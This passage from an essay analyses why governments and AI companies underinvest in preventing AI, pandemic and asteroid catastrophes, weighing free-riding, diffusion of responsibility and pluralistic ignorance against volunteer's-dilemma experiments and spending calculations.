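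Subsidies can help fund safety research when companies can't charge for most of its benefit. They suit work whose results anyone can use, such as testing methods, procedures for reporting accidents, and tools for monitoring AI systems. Other safety research also makes AI more capable. A better understanding of how models work, for example, might help developers both control them and build more powerful ones. A government that subsidises such work may increase the danger sooner while also improving the defences against it, and companies have an incentive to describe ordinary product research as safety research.

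National subsidies for safety research can correct the incentives of companies within a country, but the government paying for them is itself contributing to a global public good, so it still has a reason to hold back. Philanthropists who care equally about people everywhere and in the future have reason to contribute more, which may be why they matter so much in this field.

Liability would give AI developers a reason to prevent harm, but it works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing everyone. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, the expected harm is about $8 trillion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. In practice it is zero, because no court would exist to hear the case.

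To get round this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, and that developers be required to carry insurance. This could work well if dangerous systems tend to fail in small ways first, but it would do little about a catastrophe that came without warning.

None of these measures gives future people a say. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord suggested ombudspersons for future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. He conceded that nobody can ask future people what they want, but thought we can sometimes make a good guess, for example that they would prefer to exist.

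The harder problem is that living voters decide whether to keep such a post. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. An ombudsperson with real power over budgets would give voters and politicians more reason to abolish the post.

Even a secure representative would speak for only one country's descendants. If each of the ten countries counted its own future citizens in full but ignored other countries' future citizens, total spending would rise from $20 billion to $2,000 billion. That is ten times what a treaty that counted only living people would achieve, but still only a tenth of the right amount. Reaching $20,000 billion would take both representation and a treaty.

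## What the evidence says about each explanation

Treaties and ombudspersons for future generations address free-riding, but they would do less to move governments to act when they stay passive because other governments seem unconcerned. The two causes are hard to tell apart because free-riders can behave exactly like bystanders.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) put the dilemma in mathematical form. Each of *N* players receives *b* if anyone volunteers and nothing if nobody does. Each volunteer loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*, so a player does better by volunteering than if nobody volunteers.

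Players who can't talk to each other have no way to settle who should volunteer, so suppose each does so with the same probability *p*. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the condition for *p*. Volunteering must pay exactly as much as holding back, because otherwise everyone would do whichever paid more:

*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)]

The chance that nobody volunteers is then (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

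| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

These players all understand the danger, and none feels less responsible in a crowd. Free-riding alone therefore produces a bystander effect. But it seldom produces total inaction when helping is easy and the stakes are high, because the chance that nobody helps never exceeds *c*/*b*, the burden of helping divided by what each person loses if nobody helps. If the burden of making a phone call is a thousandth of that loss, the chance that nobody calls is less than one in a thousand, even in a huge crowd.

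*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which contradicts it. The paper explains this by assuming that people's choices are partly random, which makes it likelier that someone in a large group will volunteer.

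Kopányi-Peuker had people play a game once, in groups of up to 103, in which a single volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10. When volunteering cost €5, 31% of people volunteered in groups of three and 21% did in the group of 103, where the theory predicts less than 1%. About 22 people in that group therefore paid when one would have been enough. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer, while every group of 15 or more had at least one.

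In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) simulated an emergency more closely by giving the players someone to rescue. Of 80 participants in Copenhagen, 24 played victims, who started each round with 20 points and lost one every second. A bystander could stop the loss by giving up 4 of their own 24 points. Each bystander chose in advance how long to wait before stepping in if nobody else had.

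| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Pluralistic ignorance can't explain these results, because everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing. Campos-Mercade also doubts that diffusion of responsibility can. People who felt less responsible should have stopped helping, but most of those in larger groups were still willing to help and only waited longer, apparently hoping that someone else would pay first. This argument relies on a narrow definition of diffusion of responsibility, since people who feel less responsible may also be in less of a hurry to help.

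Participants in this experiment chose never to help about 30% of the time, and most of those choices came from the same people. If 30% of bystanders are never willing to help, the chance that a victim has nobody willing to help is 30% with one bystander but less than 1% with four.

*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), by Kyle Thomas and colleagues, describes another experiment, which varied what people knew about each other. People in groups of two or five imagined renting market stalls, each earning $1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needed help from one merchant, and whoever helped would lose half a day's earnings. If nobody helped, every merchant lost the whole dollar. Jarrett (2016), in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*, reports that more than 2,000 people took part for real money.

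When a loudspeaker told everyone that the manager needed help, people were less likely to help in groups of five than in pairs. Compared with when the loudspeaker announced the need, a person was more likely to help if they knew the others hadn't heard, and less likely if the others had heard but didn't know that person had too. In the latter case, the others would feel pressed to act, so leaving the job to them was fairly safe. The number of possible helpers cannot explain this drop, because just as many people knew of the need when the loudspeaker announced it.

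People in these games who left a job to others seem largely to have calculated that someone else would do it, so diffusion of responsibility and free-riding are hard to separate. None of the games tested pluralistic ignorance, which is a different explanation, because everyone who had to decide knew that help was needed.

### What a country's own safety is worth

A free-riding country ignores what its spending does for foreigners and future generations, but it should still pay for protection that is worth the price to its own citizens. If a large country fails to do even that, free-riding between countries can't be the reason.

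A $10 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would avert 3,400 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. Governments price such reductions with the value of a statistical life, an amount per death averted based on what people are willing to pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. At $13 million per death averted, the programme would be worth about $44 billion to Americans alone, more than four times its cost. It would be worth about $650 million to five million New Zealanders, so New Zealand has good reason to wait for someone else to pay.

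Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend much more on prevention even if it gives no weight to future generations. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The $10 billion programme would need to remove only a thousandth of that 1% risk to justify its cost.

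Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In Jones's model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1% (at least 0.01)
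- the risk itself (1%)
- the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption (180)

The product is 1.8%. In the full model, the best level of spending is at least 1% of GDP a year in most cases and averages more than 8%. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, while the philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

The main objection is that the assumed reductions in risk are guesses. In Jones's central case, spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total. Nobody has measured either number. Jones finds that spending nothing can be right if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

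The size of the risk is also disputed. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* lists estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. At the 2030 figure, eliminating the risk would be worth only $4.4 billion to Americans, so the $10 billion programme could not pay for itself by then. At the 2050 figure, the programme would have to remove a thirtieth of the risk to break even. The tournament's AI experts put the risk by 2050 at 1.1%, which would lower the required reduction to about a thousandth. These forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

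Pandemics allow a firmer test because Covid-19 shows what is at stake. It killed 1.3 million Americans, a loss of about $17 trillion if each life is valued at $13 million. The Biden administration's budget for 2023 asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats. Shulman and Thornley list some of its measures, including better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses. Congress did not provide the money. To justify its cost, the plan would have had to lower the chance of another such pandemic by half a percentage point, or by about one and a half points if the lives of the mostly elderly victims are valued at a third as much.

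Free-riding between countries cannot explain that decision, since this calculation includes only Americans. Pluralistic ignorance can't easily explain it either, because in 2022 everyone knew that pandemics happen. Availability bias, the habit of judging dangers by remembered examples, can't easily explain it because everyone still remembered Covid-19 vividly. Some members of Congress may have doubted that the money would work.

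The evidence better supports short political terms as an explanation. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Voters' weak sense of scale, known as scope neglect, could make this worse, because a politician gains little extra credit for preventing a far larger disaster.

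### Asteroids

Asteroid detection is a case where one country could act alone. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Even if such an impact killed only one American in ten, the expected toll would be about 5,700 American deaths per century, a loss valued at about $74 billion. NASA's search cost about $4 million a year for much of the 2000s. It has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of them is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

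Here the economic theory is right that a country with enough at stake will pay even if others contribute little. People in experiments behave similarly. In *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, Healy and Pate (2009) charged some players 20 cents for volunteering and others 60 cents. In pairs where both players knew the costs, the low-cost player volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16%. The United States, with its telescopes and space agency, was like the low-cost player.

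The theory explains the timing less well. Scientists proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, yet NASA did not commit to finding the large asteroids until 1998, although the United States had about as much at stake in 1980. In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark scars as wide as Earth. That month, a U.S. House committee told NASA to plan a search. Seeing an impact seems to have mattered, as availability bias would predict, though better digital cameras were also making the search cheaper.

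In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. Congress had made one agency responsible, which is the remedy implied by the bystander explanation, but it did not provide enough money. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's budget for near-Earth objects had risen from $4 million to $40 million in five years, and that it had found only about 10% of these asteroids. By 2025 it had found a little under half. The delay may not be neglect of an existential risk, because an asteroid of that size could destroy a city but not civilisation.

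### AI in 2026

AI companies are neither ordinary bystanders nor ordinary free-riders. A company that trains a more powerful model earns money by exposing other people to a risk, so its incentives are worse than those of a free-rider, who only fails to pay for safety.

Most of those involved know that people are worried. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and a Gallup poll found that 80% wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. The two public polls cover all kinds of worries, including jobs and privacy, so they don't show how many people fear extinction.

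On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These steps cost little compared with delaying a new model, so a company might take them whatever its reasons for not doing more.

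On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more demanding agreement, in which AI companies would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

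A company that offers to hold back if its rivals do the same probably sees the danger but would lose by stopping alone. This suggests that incentives explain the neglect better than unawareness does, but it doesn't show that the company would keep its promise.

Suppose two companies each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a company that holds back alone gets 0. If a company that races alone gets 4, both will break any agreement they can't enforce. If it gets only 2, perhaps because the winner would also face the danger, each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. A company might make the same public offer in either case. Letting outsiders inspect its training runs would be better evidence of good faith and would also help with Kaplan's worry about gaming.

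Incentives are unlikely to be the only cause. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate an AI system's dangers are the most likely to deploy it. The most optimistic company may therefore set the pace, and it might refuse a joint limit because it sees no need for one.

### Where the predictions differ

Diffusion of responsibility predicts that people will do less when they learn that many others are already working on a risk, while pluralistic ignorance predicts that they will do more when they learn that many others are worried. Neither discovery changes what a free-rider gains by paying, as long as the next dollar still buys the same amount of safety. If others have already done the most useful work, a free-rider will cut back too, so an experiment on diffusion of responsibility has to hold the value of each contribution fixed.

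Roy-Stang and Davies have proposed surveys on AI risk, but the closest evidence so far comes from climate change. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that 66 to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while people guessed that only 37 to 43% did. Decades of public debate and polling had not corrected the mistake, so pluralistic ignorance can last much longer than the few minutes of a smoke experiment.

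In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), Peter Andre and colleagues found that Americans in their experiment greatly underestimated how many others tried to fight climate change and how many thought that people should. Correcting these beliefs made people more willing to act, as pluralistic ignorance predicts. Diffusion of responsibility instead predicts that people will do less when they learn that others are already acting. The result also fits public goods experiments, in which some players give more when others give.

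The growth of AI safety work is weaker evidence of the same kind. The number of people in the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, even though newcomers could see that others were already at work. But AI was advancing quickly and funders were offering more jobs, which could have hidden a moderate diffusion effect.

The best way to test for free-riding is to change the incentives. An enforceable agreement that binds each party only if the others sign is a better test than a subsidy or a fine. A free-rider who understands the risk has reason to sign such an agreement, while someone who sees no danger does not. A subsidy or a fine should change the behavior of both, because even someone who doesn't believe in the danger wants the money.
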